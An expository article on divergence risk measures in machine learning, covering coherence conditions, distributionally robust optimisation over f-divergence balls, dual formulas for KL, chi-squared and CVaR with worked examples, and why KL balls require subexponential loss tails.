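# Divergence risk measures: replacing the average loss with a worst case over nearby distributions

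## What does it mean to replace the average loss with a risk measure?

The usual way to score a learning system, or any other decision, is by its average loss on the data. A divergence risk measure instead uses the largest average loss that reweighting the same data can produce, with a limit on how much the weights may change. The idea comes from finance and operations research, where people had to make decisions without knowing the exact probabilities. In machine learning, people use it to train models when rare large errors matter or the training data may not match the conditions of use.

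### The average and what it hides

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Training usually means choosing, from a family of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Let P be the data distribution, which in practice puts probability 1/n on each of n training examples, and let X be the loss of a model on an example drawn from P. ERM then picks the model with the smallest average loss, E_P[X].

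Suppose model A loses 1 on every case, while model B loses 100 on one case in 100 and nothing on the rest. Both have an average loss of 1, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) ranks them equally, and it would favor B if B's loss of 100 fell to 99. The models differ in the tail, the part of the distribution where the largest losses lie.

Whether B is acceptable depends on what a loss of 99 stands for. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the example of a medical treatment policy, which should work well on average and also protect each patient from a worst-case outcome. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Tailoring to the Tails*, describe two other settings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, an extreme loss can be disastrous. Where each loss belongs to a person, the tail consists of the people the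 model serves worst.

### Four conditions on a replacement

A *risk measure* R turns a distribution of losses into one number. The average is the simplest example, and the maximum loss is another. Training with a risk measure means picking the model whose loss X has the smallest R(X), whereas ERM picks the model with the smallest average loss E_P[X].

Many rules that look sensible have undesirable properties. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. Finance usually counts payoffs, so large values are good (*Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification*, 2025). The conditions below are stated for losses, so the signs are reversed.

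The first is monotonicity, which requires that R(X) ≤ R(Y) whenever X ≤ Y on every case. A model that does at least as well on every example must not get a worse score. The mean plus one standard deviation violates this. A model with a loss of 1 on every case scores 1 under that rule. If its loss drops to 0 on a tenth of the cases, the mean falls to 0.9 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3, so its score worsens to 1.2.

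Subadditivity requires R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), so the risk of a total loss is at most the sum of the risks of its parts. Quantiles are not subadditive. Suppose a system has two components, each of which breaks down with probability 4%, independently of the other, and causes a loss only when it does. The 95% quantile of each loss is 0, because the probability of a breakdown is below 5%. But at least one component breaks down with probability 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is above 0 and exceeds the sum of the separate quantiles.

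The main reason to require positive homogeneity, R(aX) = aR(X) for every a ≥ 0, is that the ranking of models shouldn't depend on whether the loss is measured in bits or nats (natural-logarithm units). Together with subadditivity, it makes R a convex function of the loss. If R is also monotone, a loss that is convex in the model's parameters gives a convex objective, which keeps the optimisation manageable.

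The last property is translation equivariance, R(X + c) = R(X) + c. Adding a constant to every loss, such as a penalty on the size of the model, adds the same constant to the risk. A loss that always equals c therefore has risk c, so risk is in the same units as loss, and model A has a risk of exactly 1 under every coherent measure.

The average meets all four conditions, with equality in the second. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* notes that no other coherent measure has this additivity. This matters in practice because an average is a sum with one term per training example, while a general risk measure depends on how the losses compare with one another. The training problem then no longer splits up by example, at least until one rewrites it with auxiliary variables, using the dual formula of the next section.

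### A worst case over reweighted data

Artzner et al., and later Delbaen, proved that every coherent risk measure with a certain continuity property is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). Choosing such a measure as R therefore means choosing which distributions to guard against. This set is called the *ambiguity set*, and *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) means choosing a model or decision by its worst expected loss over such a set.

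Early work in DRO defined the set of distributions by their moments, for instance all those with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always contains some that a large sample would rule out. The alternative is to include only distributions close to the data, with closeness measured by, for example, an f-divergence.

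Let Q be an alternative to P. The ratio dQ/dP gives each example a *weight*, which says how much more or less it counts under Q than under P. With n examples the weights w₁, …, wₙ are nonnegative numbers whose average is 1. Now take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The *f-divergence* of Q from P is

D_f(Q, P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)] = (f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)) / n.

We can think of f(w) as the penalty for giving an example weight w. The penalty is zero if every weight stays at 1. The divergence is defined to be infinite if Q gives positive probability to anything that has zero probability under P, so reweighting cannot add a bad case that the data do not contain, though it can make one that they do contain count eight times over.

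The *divergence risk measure* with radius ε is then

R(X) = sup { E_Q[X] : D_f(Q, P) ≤ ε },

the largest expected loss over all Q whose divergence from P is at most ε. Its coherence is easy to check. Each E_Q is monotone and scales with the loss, and taking the largest of them preserves both properties. The worst Q for X + Y can do no more harm to X than the worst Q for X alone, and likewise for Y, which gives subadditivity. And since every Q has total probability 1, a constant c adds exactly c.

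Most of the literature uses one of a few choices of f. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(x) = x log x − x + 1. Many texts write x log x alone, which gives the same divergence because the weights average 1. The chi-squared divergence has f(x) = (x − 1)². Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, list it as the "modified" chi-squared distance, and their tables also include it with a factor of one half. A radius from one paper may therefore need converting before it is used with another paper's definition.

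*Conditional value at risk* at level α (CVaR) is the average of the worst 1 − α share of the losses. It fits the scheme if f is 0 for weights between 0 and 1/(1 − α) and infinite for larger weights, which caps the weights at 1/(1 − α). The worst-case distribution gives this maximum weight to the worst 1 − α share of the losses, which uses up all the probability, and weight 0 to the rest. On a sample of n losses, this amounts to averaging the k largest, with k about (1 − α)n. The radius ε has no effect because the divergence is always 0 or infinite, so α alone determines which distributions are allowed. At α = 0 the cap is 1. Weights that average 1 and never exceed 1 must all equal 1, so Q = P and the risk measure is the plain average. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the maximum loss.

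The two models from the beginning show the effect. Model B's risk depends only on how much weight a nearby distribution can put on the single bad case.

| Risk measure | f(x) | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (CVaR, α = 0) | 0 up to x = 1, infinite above | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, ε = 0.1 | (x − 1)² | 1 | about 4.1 |
| KL, ε = 0.1 | x log x − x + 1 | 1 | about 8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 0 up to x = 20, infinite above | 1 | 20 |

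The table does not rank the divergences by caution, because a radius of 0.1 means a different amount of caution under KL than under chi-squared. For weights near 1, the KL penalty is only about half the chi-squared penalty. A more lasting difference is that the chi-squared penalty grows much faster as the weight increases. At a weight of 100, the penalty is about 362 under KL and 9,801 under chi-squared, so a KL ball leaves much more room for shifting probability onto very rare losses.

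Some f-divergences are unsuitable. Fröhlich and Williamson require f(0) to be finite and f(x)/x to grow without bound, and they acknowledge that these restrictions are non-standard. The second excludes the variation distance, f(x) = |x − 1|, which Ben-Tal and colleagues include in their list. With this f, moving a fixed amount of probability onto a set of cases increases the divergence by about the same amount however rare the cases are, so if losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for any positive radius.

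*Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem with a similar name. It uses the divergence to keep a probability distribution over models near a reference distribution, while every data point keeps its ordinary weight. With KL, the solution gives more weight to models with low average loss, whereas a KL risk measure gives more weight to data points with high loss.

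### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

There are two reasons to want a worst case of this kind. The first is *risk aversion*. A risk-averse person may trust P completely but mind large losses more than in proportion to their size, and the reweighting expresses that preference. They would accept a somewhat higher average loss to avoid model B's one catastrophe in a hundred.

Someone who is *ambiguity averse* doubts P itself. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction between known and unknown probabilities to Keynes and Knight, both in 1921, and say that Daniel Ellsberg made it famous with a thought experiment in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, even when the second offers odds as good or better.

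In learning, the doubt arises because extreme losses are rare, so a finite sample tends to contain too few of them. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest that a cautious learner should pretend the tail is heavier than it looks. A loss that occurs once in a thousand cases is absent from a sample of 500 about 61% of the time. A divergence ball around the sample can only increase the share of losses already in it, so in those 61% of samples it can't account for the missing loss. The method therefore helps much less when the sample contains no tail losses than when it contains a few.

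The formula is the same whether it expresses doubt about P or a dislike of large losses, and Fröhlich and Williamson say the decision maker's intention determines which. The intention still affects how the radius ε should be chosen. If ε stands for doubt about P, it should shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem then becomes ordinary optimisation under the true distribution. A dislike of large losses doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it gives no such reason to shrink ε.

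Löhr and colleagues argue that a learner needs both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, and should keep them separate. They note that CVaR guards against reweightings of an estimated distribution, but if the estimate is wrong, the true distribution may not be among those reweightings. Their method therefore has separate settings for the CVaR level and for the size of a set of distributions that are plausible given the training data. This set grows where there are few similar training examples. The method is averse to ambiguity and neutral to risk when the CVaR level is set to the plain average, and the reverse when the set contains only the single best estimate. A divergence risk measure uses one number for both attitudes, which is simpler but makes it harder to say what a given ε is meant to protect against.

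### Where the pieces came from

Kuhn and colleagues credit the first distributionally robust problem to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The theory of coherent risk measures arose separately four decades later, when Artzner and colleagues examined rules then in use, including those of the American securities regulator and methods based on quantiles. They showed that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure.

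Operations researchers first used balls defined by a divergence for particular problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Klabjan and co-authors, who used the chi-squared statistic for unknown demand in inventory control, and by Calafiore, who used KL for portfolios. Calafiore's method required solving one optimisation problem inside another. Ben-Tal and colleagues treated f-divergences in general, derived the balls as approximate confidence sets for unknown probabilities, and showed that for most of the usual choices of f the worst-case problem reduces to a single optimisation problem that standard methods can solve efficiently. Their discussion paper dates from 2011, and they published the article in *Management Science* in 2013.

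Such balls were already a common tool in machine learning when Fröhlich and Williamson asked which f to choose. Their paper *Tailoring to the Tails* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) is purely theoretical. It mainly argues that choosing f amounts to choosing how sensitive the risk measure is to the tail, and that KL in particular suits subexponential losses, whose tails are no heavier than an exponential distribution's.

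## How is the worst case over a divergence ball computed?

A divergence risk measure is defined as a maximum over distributions. Computing it directly means finding n weights for n training examples, or infinitely many for a continuous loss. Lagrange duality replaces this search with a minimization over two numbers, λ and μ, regardless of sample size. A formula then gives the worst-case weights from λ and μ.

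All the calculations below use a sample of ten losses, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 11, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 9. Reweighting the sample affects the expected loss only through q, the probability assigned to the large loss. The expected loss is then 1 + 10q.

### Deriving the dual formula

W denotes the weights dQ/dP, and all expectations are under P. The problem is to choose W ≥ 0 to maximise E[XW], subject to E[W] = 1 and E[f(W)] ≤ ε.

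The Lagrangian attaches a price to each constraint. Let λ > 0 be the price of a unit of divergence and λμ the price of a unit of total probability (writing the second price as a product keeps the final formula tidy). The objective becomes

E[XW] + λ(ε − E[f(W)]) + λμ(1 − E[W]).

If W satisfies both constraints, the second term is at least 0 and the third is exactly 0, so the whole expression is at least E[XW]. Collecting the terms that contain W gives

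λ(ε + μ + E[(X/λ − μ)W − f(W)]).

Now drop the two constraints and maximise over every W ≥ 0. Nothing links the examples to one another any more, so we can choose each weight separately. For an example with y = X/λ − μ, the largest possible value of yw − f(w) is the convex conjugate g(y), by definition. Every λ > 0 and every real μ therefore give an upper bound on the risk, and the dual formula states that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

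R(X) = inf over λ > 0 and real μ of λ(ε + μ + E g(X/λ − μ)).

Proving that the upper bound equals the worst case requires a theorem. Dommel and Pichler (2020), in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*, use a standard condition from convex optimisation, which requires some choice of weights to have a divergence strictly below ε. Setting every weight to 1 meets this condition, because the divergence is then 0 and ε is positive. Kuhn and colleagues give a proof that assumes ε > 0 and that f is continuous at 1. They credit the result to Ben-Tal and colleagues for discrete data distributions and to Shapiro (2017) for general ones.

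### What λ and μ do

The w that achieves the supremum in g(y) is the derivative g′(y). The worst-case weights are therefore

W = g′(X/λ − μ),

evaluated at the best λ and μ. Setting the derivative of the dual objective with respect to μ to zero gives E[W] = 1, so μ is what makes the weights average 1. Doing the same for λ gives E[f(W)] = ε, so the worst case uses up the whole radius. Dommel and Pichler prove that any λ > 0 and μ that solve these two equations are optimal. Since g is convex, g′ never decreases, and a larger loss never gets a smaller weight.

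λ has the units of the loss. It is the rate at which the risk grows with the radius, so a small increase δ in ε raises R(X) by about λδ. It also controls how steeply the weights rise with the loss, and a smaller λ means a steeper rise. The product λμ is a reference loss. For both KL and chi-squared, an example whose loss equals λμ keeps a weight of exactly 1, and examples above it gain weight at the expense of those below.

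In the degenerate case, the ball is large enough to contain a distribution that puts all its probability on the largest loss, and the risk equals that loss. No positive λ then achieves the minimum, and the formula approaches the risk only as λ goes to 0. In the ten-loss sample, this happens once the radius reaches log 10 (about 2.3) for KL or 9 for chi-squared.

The formula also gives a second proof of coherence, which Dommel and Pichler spell out. If every loss doubles, doubling λ leaves X/λ unchanged, and the expression doubles. If every loss rises by c, raising μ by c/λ leaves the argument of g unchanged and adds c to the total. Monotonicity holds because g never decreases, and subadditivity follows from the convexity of g.

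For training, the main benefit of the dual form is that minimising over models and minimising over λ and μ become a single minimisation, whereas the original definition would need a maximisation inside every step. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the merged objective is jointly convex in the parameters and the dual variables, as *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes. A later section covers the difficulties of doing this on small random batches of data.

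### KL: entropic value at risk

For f(x) = x log x − x + 1 the conjugate is g(y) = exp(y) − 1. The expression to minimise is then λ(ε + μ − 1 + exp(−μ) E exp(X/λ)). Setting its derivative in μ to zero gives μ = log E exp(X/λ), and substituting this back leaves a single variable:

R(X) = inf over λ > 0 of λ(ε + log E exp(X/λ)).

The weights are exp(X/λ) divided by its average. They grow exponentially with the loss and never reach zero. The formula is useful only if E exp(X/λ) is finite for some λ, which limits how heavy the loss's tail can be (the subject of the next section).

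In the ten-loss sample with ε = 0.25, the best λ is about 6.1 and μ is about 0.51. The loss of 11 gets a weight of 3.64 and each loss of 1 gets 0.71. This raises the probability of the large loss from 10% to about 36%, so the risk is about 4.64. The reference loss λμ is about 3.1, somewhat above the mean.

Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced this risk measure under the name in the title, usually shortened to EVaR. "Value at risk" is the financial term for a quantile of the loss, and the connection comes from Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities. For any λ > 0, the probability that X reaches a is at most E exp((X − a)/λ). Suppose we want this bound to equal 1 − α. Solving for a gives

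a = λ(log(1/(1 − α)) + log E exp(X/λ)),

and the α-quantile of the loss cannot exceed a. Choosing the λ that makes a smallest gives the KL risk with radius ε = log(1/(1 − α)). EVaR at level α is therefore the best upper bound on the α-quantile that Chernoff's inequality can supply.

EVaR is also an upper bound on CVaR at the same level, because CVaR's worst-case distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/(1 − α)), which puts it on the edge of the ball. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives closed forms for the quantile, CVaR and EVaR of a normal distribution. With mean 0, standard deviation 1 and α = 0.95, the quantile is 1.64, CVaR is 2.06 and EVaR is 2.45.

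Converting ε to α helps show whether a radius is large. A level of 0.95 corresponds to ε = log 20, or about 3.0, whereas ε = 0.25 corresponds to a level of only 0.22. In the ten-loss sample, CVaR at level 0.22 is about 2.3, which is barely above the mean and only half the KL value of 4.64, so the inequality between CVaR and EVaR can be very loose.

### Chi-squared: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

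For f(x) = (x − 1)², the conjugate is g(y) = y + y²/4 for y ≥ −2 and g(y) = −1 for y < −2. The second piece arises because weights cannot be negative. Fröhlich and Williamson warn that some tables list only the first piece, which is the conjugate when negative weights are allowed.

Suppose first that no example falls in the second piece. The dual objective is then

λε + E[X] + E[(X − λμ)²]/(4λ).

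The best reference loss λμ is the mean, which turns the last term into Var(X)/(4λ). Minimising over λ gives λ = √(Var(X)/(4ε)), and the risk is

R(X) = E[X] + √(ε Var(X)).

The weights increase linearly with the loss: W = 1 + √ε (X − E[X])/√Var(X). In the ten-loss sample with ε = 0.25, λ is 3 and the risk is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The large loss gets weight 2.5 and the others about 0.83 each. Statisticians have taken an interest in this divergence because the formula connects a worst case with a penalty on variance.

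But the identity holds only when the smallest loss keeps a nonnegative weight, which requires √ε (E[X] − min X) to be at most the standard deviation. It cannot hold for all losses, because the worst case is monotone and mean plus standard deviation is not. In the previous section's counterexample, the loss is 1 on nine tenths of the cases and 0 on the rest. With ε = 1, the identity would give a risk of 1.2, although the largest loss is 1, and the straight-line formula would give the zero losses a weight of −2. The actual chi-squared risk is 1, and the identity holds for this model only up to ε = 1/9.

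Beyond that point the worst case gives weight 0 to the smallest losses and the mean-deviation formula overstates the risk. One can still remove λ and keep a one-variable problem. Writing (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0,

R(X) = inf over η of η + √((1 + ε) E[(X − η)₊²]).

Only losses above the best η affect the value. In the sample with ε = 0.25, the best η is −4, so all ten losses count, and the formula again gives −4 + 7.5 = 3.5. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives formulas of this kind for a family of divergences with power-shaped f, and interprets them to mean that protecting against shifted distributions amounts to optimising the tail of the loss.

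### CVaR: a threshold and the average excess above it

For CVaR, whose f only caps the weights at 1/(1 − α), the conjugate is g(y) = (y)₊/(1 − α). With τ = λμ the dual objective becomes

λε + τ + E[(X − τ)₊]/(1 − α).

λ now appears only in the first term. Letting it go to 0 removes that term, and the radius with it. What remains is the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = inf over τ of τ + E[(X − τ)₊]/(1 − α).

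The best τ is the α-quantile of the loss. At level 0.8 in the ten-loss sample, τ is 1, the average excess over τ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and dividing by 0.2 gives 5. The risk is 1 + 5 = 6, which is also the average of the two largest losses, 11 and 1. The loss of 11 has the maximum weight of 5, which gives it half of the probability. The other losses are tied at 1, so the remaining half can be split among them in any way that respects the cap. An even split gives each a weight of 0.56.

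Because g has a kink at zero, CVaR can stay the same when some losses fall. If eight of the nine losses of 1 fall to 0, CVaR at level 0.8 stays at 6. With ε = 0.25, the chi-squared risk falls from 3.5 to about 2.84 and the KL risk from 4.64 to about 4.08, because both gave those eight losses positive weight. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti call sensitivity to such improvements strong monotonicity and prove it for EVaR. The exception is when the ball is so large that only the maximum loss counts, in which case EVaR also stays the same.

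The kink also affects computation. The usual way to remove it is a linear program with an extra variable and constraint for every sample point. EVaR needs neither, because its objective is smooth and convex if the loss is smooth and convex in the decision. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti found in tests on portfolio problems that optimising EVaR took about as long as optimising CVaR, and was faster for larger samples. They also mention methods that handle the kink directly and make CVaR practical for large samples, so EVaR's advantage is smaller than the comparison with the linear program suggests.

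### Equal radii are not equal caution

| Risk measure | Weight of each loss of 1 | Weight of the loss of 11 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chi-squared, ε = 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| KL, ε = 0.25 | 0.71 | 3.64 | 4.64 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 | 6 |

The chi-squared and KL rows have the same radius and quite different risks. For very small radii the difference is a matter of scale. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expands the conjugate of a smooth divergence around zero as g(y) ≈ y + y²/(2f″(1)), where f″(1) is the curvature of f at a weight of 1. Putting this into the dual formula and minimising as in the chi-squared case gives

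R(X) ≈ E[X] + √(2ε Var(X)/f″(1)).

The curvature is 2 for chi-squared and 1 for KL, so a small KL ball of radius ε gives about the same worst-case loss as a chi-squared ball of radius 2ε.

At larger radii, the worst case depends on the shape of the whole loss distribution, and the factor of 2 no longer holds. For the KL ball with ε = 0.25, the approximation gives 4.12 in the ten-loss sample, below the actual risk of 4.64 because the sample is skewed. A chi-squared ball needs a radius of 0.78, about three times the KL radius, to give the same risk. To reach CVaR's value of 6, the radii must be 0.51 for KL and 1.78 for chi-squared, a ratio of about 3.5.

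A stricter comparison uses a ball that contains every distribution CVaR guards against, so that the ball's risk is at least as high as CVaR for every possible loss. For chi-squared, the bound in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a radius of α/(1 − α), which is 4 at level 0.8. The corresponding KL radius is log 5, or about 1.6. On the ten-loss sample, these two balls give risks of 8 and about 9.6, well above the CVaR of 6. Two divergences can give the same risk on one loss distribution and different risks on another, so comparisons between them should report the radii and how they were matched.

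### Fixing the price instead of the radius

Instead of limiting the divergence, one can charge for it at a fixed rate λ and take the largest value of E_Q[X] − λD_f(Q, P) over all Q. The same derivation applies, without the term λε and with μ as the only variable left to minimise over. For KL the result is

λ log E exp(X/λ),

known as the *entropic risk*. It approaches the average as λ grows and the largest loss as λ goes to 0. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that Li and colleagues proposed a version for training data in 2021. In machine learning it goes by the name of tilted ERM.

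For a single loss distribution, the constrained and penalised forms give the same weights. At λ = 6.1, the entropic risk of the ten-loss sample is about 3.12, with the same weights as the KL ball of radius ε = 0.25, and adding λε gives the ball's worst-case loss of 4.64. When the loss distribution changes, the constrained form requires a new λ to keep the size of the reweighting fixed. The penalised form uses the same λ throughout, so a model with more spread-out losses faces a stronger reweighting.

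Positive homogeneity therefore fails, since its proof relied on rescaling λ along with the losses. With λ = 10, the entropic risk of the sample is about 2.59. If every loss doubles, the risk rises to about 6.94, which is more than twice as much. Subadditivity fails in the same example, because the doubled loss is X + X and its risk exceeds R(X) + R(X). Monotonicity and translation equivariance still hold. Convexity also holds, meaning that the risk of an average of two losses is at most the average of their risks. The entropic risk is therefore a *convex* risk measure but not a coherent one, and a convex loss still gives a convex training problem.

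Changing the units of the loss can therefore reverse a ranking. At λ = 10, the ten-loss sample has an entropic risk of 2.59 and a model that always loses 3 has a risk of 3, so the sample ranks as the better model. If every loss doubles and λ stays at 10, the risks become 6.94 and 6, and the constant model ranks first. To avoid this, λ must be rescaled by the same factor as the loss.

A fixed λ still limits the reweighting if the losses have a known range. Suppose they all lie between 0 and B. Moving from P to Q can raise the expected loss by at most B, and in the worst case the penalty cannot exceed this increase, so the divergence is at most B/λ. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses this argument for the penalised chi-squared objective. The bound can be far from tight. For the ten-loss sample with λ = 3 and B = 11, it allows a chi-squared divergence of 3.67,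 while the worst case has a divergence of 0.25.

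## Why do Kullback-Leibler balls go with subexponential tails?

The worst-case average loss over a KL ball is finite at every radius if the tail probability P(X > a) of the loss X falls at least exponentially fast as a grows. If the tail probability falls more slowly, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Two models with such losses both have infinite risk, so the risk measure cannot be used to rank them.

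### The theorem and its proof

Let X be a nonnegative loss and ε any positive radius. The KL risk R(X) is finite exactly when E exp(sX) is finite for some s > 0. A loss that meets this condition is *subexponential*. Equivalently, there are positive constants C and c such that P(X > a) ≤ C exp(−ca) for every a.

One direction follows from the dual formula for KL, where setting λ = 1/s gives an upper bound:

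R(X) ≤ (ε + log E exp(sX))/s.

For the other direction, we can build a distribution in the ball that has a large expected loss. Let t = P(X > a), and let P_a be the data distribution restricted to the cases with a loss above a. Its weights are 1/t on those cases and 0 elsewhere, so its KL divergence from P is log(1/t). Now mix a small share δ of it into the data: Q = (1 − δ)P + δP_a. KL is convex in Q, so this mixture has a divergence of at most δ log(1/t). With δ = ε/log(1/t), which is below 1 once a is large, Q lies in the ball. Every loss under P_a exceeds a, so the expected loss under Q is at least δa, and

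R(X) ≥ εa / log(1/P(X > a)).

If R(X) is finite, this inequality rearranges to P(X > a) ≤ exp(−εa/R(X)) for all large a. The tail therefore decays at least exponentially, so E exp(sX) is finite for every s below ε/R(X). The argument also works for losses that can be negative, as long as their mean is finite.

KL is so sensitive to the tail because of its logarithm. If we move a fraction δ of the probability onto an event of probability t, the KL divergence grows only like log(1/t) as the event gets rarer. The chi-squared divergence is δ²(1/t − 1), which grows much faster. A KL ball of radius 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, while a chi-squared ball of the same radius can raise it to only 0.03%. The chi-squared risk of a nonnegative loss is finite whenever the loss has a finite variance.

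Mixing also explains why the radius doesn't affect whether the risk is finite. Suppose Q has divergence ε₂ from P, and ε₁ is smaller. A mixture that gives Q weight ε₁/ε₂ and P the remaining weight has divergence at most ε₁ and keeps at least that fraction of Q's expected loss. The risk at radius ε₂ is therefore at most ε₂/ε₁ times the risk at radius ε₁. Dommel and Pichler derive this inequality from the dual formula for divergence risk measures in general. It implies that if the risk is infinite at one radius, it is also infinite at every smaller positive radius.

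### Generous weights, strict losses

The worst-case expected loss is E[XW], where W denotes the weights. For any number x and any w ≥ 0,

xw ≤ exp(x) + w log w − w.

Applying this inequality to sX and W and averaging shows that E[XW] is finite whenever both E exp(sX) and E[W log W] are. A KL ball limits only E[W log W]. The set of variables for which E[W log W] is finite is called L log L, and the set of subexponential variables is called L exp.

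L log L is very large, since it contains every variable with a finite moment of some order above 1, and also some variables with no such moment. For instance, if P(W > w) falls like 1/(w (log w)³), then E[W log W] is finite but E[W^p] is infinite for every p > 1. L exp is correspondingly small. All its members have finite moments of every order, but so do many variables outside it. Fröhlich and Williamson conclude that KL allows almost arbitrary reweighting of the tail, which is why only losses with very light tails have a finite worst case. Both sets belong to the general theory of Orlicz norms, which the next section uses to match other divergences to other tails.

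CVaR gives another way to recognise losses in L exp. For a standard exponential loss, CVaR at level α is 1 + log(1/(1 − α)). A nonnegative loss is subexponential exactly when its CVaR grows no faster than some multiple of this expression as α approaches 1.

Fröhlich and Williamson interpret an infinite risk as a preference. Someone who uses the KL risk measure would prefer any subexponential loss, however large, to one that is not subexponential, and no guaranteed gain would persuade them to accept the one that is not. Few people have that preference about log-normal losses, for example.

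"Subexponential" has two opposite meanings. Here, by analogy with "sub-Gaussian", it means a tail no heavier than some exponential, but in extreme value theory and insurance it usually means a tail heavier than any exponential. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) uses the second sense, for log-normal losses and for Weibull losses with tails like exp(−√a), both of which have infinite KL risk.

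### Four losses at a radius of 0.1

For a standard exponential loss X, the worst-case weights exp(X/λ) turn the distribution into another exponential with a larger mean m. Its KL divergence from the original is m − 1 − log m. Setting the divergence to 0.1 gives a KL risk of m ≈ 1.52.

For a standard normal loss, the same weights shift the mean to m without changing the variance. The divergence is m²/2, so the risk is √(2ε), or about 0.45. Kuhn and colleagues note that the risk has a closed form whenever the loss is a linear function of normal data. This closed form is the mean plus √(2ε) standard deviations, so the small-radius approximation from the previous section is exact at any radius.

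A log-normal loss X has E exp(sX) = ∞ for every s > 0. So does a Pareto loss, whose tail probability P(X > a) decays as a power of a.

| Loss | P(X > a) for large a | Mean | KL risk | Chi-squared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | roughly exp(−a²/2) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Standard exponential | exp(−a) | 1 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Log-normal | roughly exp(−(log a)²/2) | 1.65 | infinite | 2.33 |
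| Pareto with exponent 3 | a⁻³ | 1.5 | infinite | 1.77 |

The Pareto loss has a smaller variance than the exponential one (0.75 against 1), so even a small variance doesn't guarantee a finite KL risk.

In a learning problem, the tail of the loss depends on both the errors and the loss function. If prediction errors are standard normal, the squared error has a tail of about exp(−a/2), and its KL risk at ε = 0.1 is about 1.77. If the errors follow a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution, the squared error has a tail of exp(−√a) and an infinite KL risk, but the absolute error is still subexponential. The log loss −log U, where U is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, is subexponential exactly when the average of U^(−s) is finite for some s > 0. This fails if the model gives the correct answer a probability near zero too often.

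### Real samples have a largest loss

Training uses a finite sample, so the KL risk cannot exceed the largest loss in that sample, which is finite. One could therefore object that infinite risks never occur in practice. Fröhlich and Williamson grant this and call unbounded tails a useful idealisation for modelling how often extreme events happen.

But an infinite risk still matters for finite samples, because the estimate keeps growing with the sample size. For the Pareto loss with exponent 3, the largest of n losses is about n^(1/3). The table gives the highest probability that a distribution in a KL ball of radius 0.1 can put on this one loss, and how much that alone raises the expected loss above its mean of 1.5.

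| n | Largest loss | Its highest probability | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 22 | 2.3% | 0.45 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 10⁸ | 464 | 0.79% | 3.7 |

The increase grows without bound, like n^(1/3)/log n. The full empirical KL risk is higher still, since other large losses gain weight too. At n = 10⁸, the single largest loss counts as much as about 800,000 ordinary examples. Its contribution also varies widely, lying between about 2.5 and 9.9 in nine samples out of ten, so two samples of this size can give very different risks for the same model.

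For an exponential loss, by contrast, the largest of n losses is only about log n. Its contribution falls from 0.19 at n = 10⁴ to 0.14 at n = 10⁸, while the total approaches 1.52.

If the loss is bounded, the population risk is finite and the estimate converges. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with $\phi$-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that the growth of f determines how many samples are enough. If f(x)/x grows without bound, as it does for KL, this number depends on f, the radius and the target precision, but not on P.

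Under KL that number can be large. Suppose a loss is 1 with probability one in six million and 0 otherwise. Its KL risk at ε = 0.1 is about 0.01. A sample of a million cases misses the event about 85% of the time, and the estimated risk is then 0. For the chi-squared risk to reach 0.01, the event must have probability about one in 1,200, which a much smaller sample would reveal.

The cap also becomes a modelling decision. For a Pareto loss, it largely determines the answer, because the KL risk grows nearly in proportion to it. Kruse and colleagues object similarly to earlier proposals to truncate the reference distribution, saying that the cut-off always remains somewhat arbitrary and that the truncated problem is awkward to compute.

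### What a ball contains

Kruse and colleagues study which distributions lie inside a ball, and in particular how heavy their tails can be. They show that a small ball contains the same range of tail behavior as a large one. The mixing argument explains this too, because even a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution determines the far tail of the mixture.

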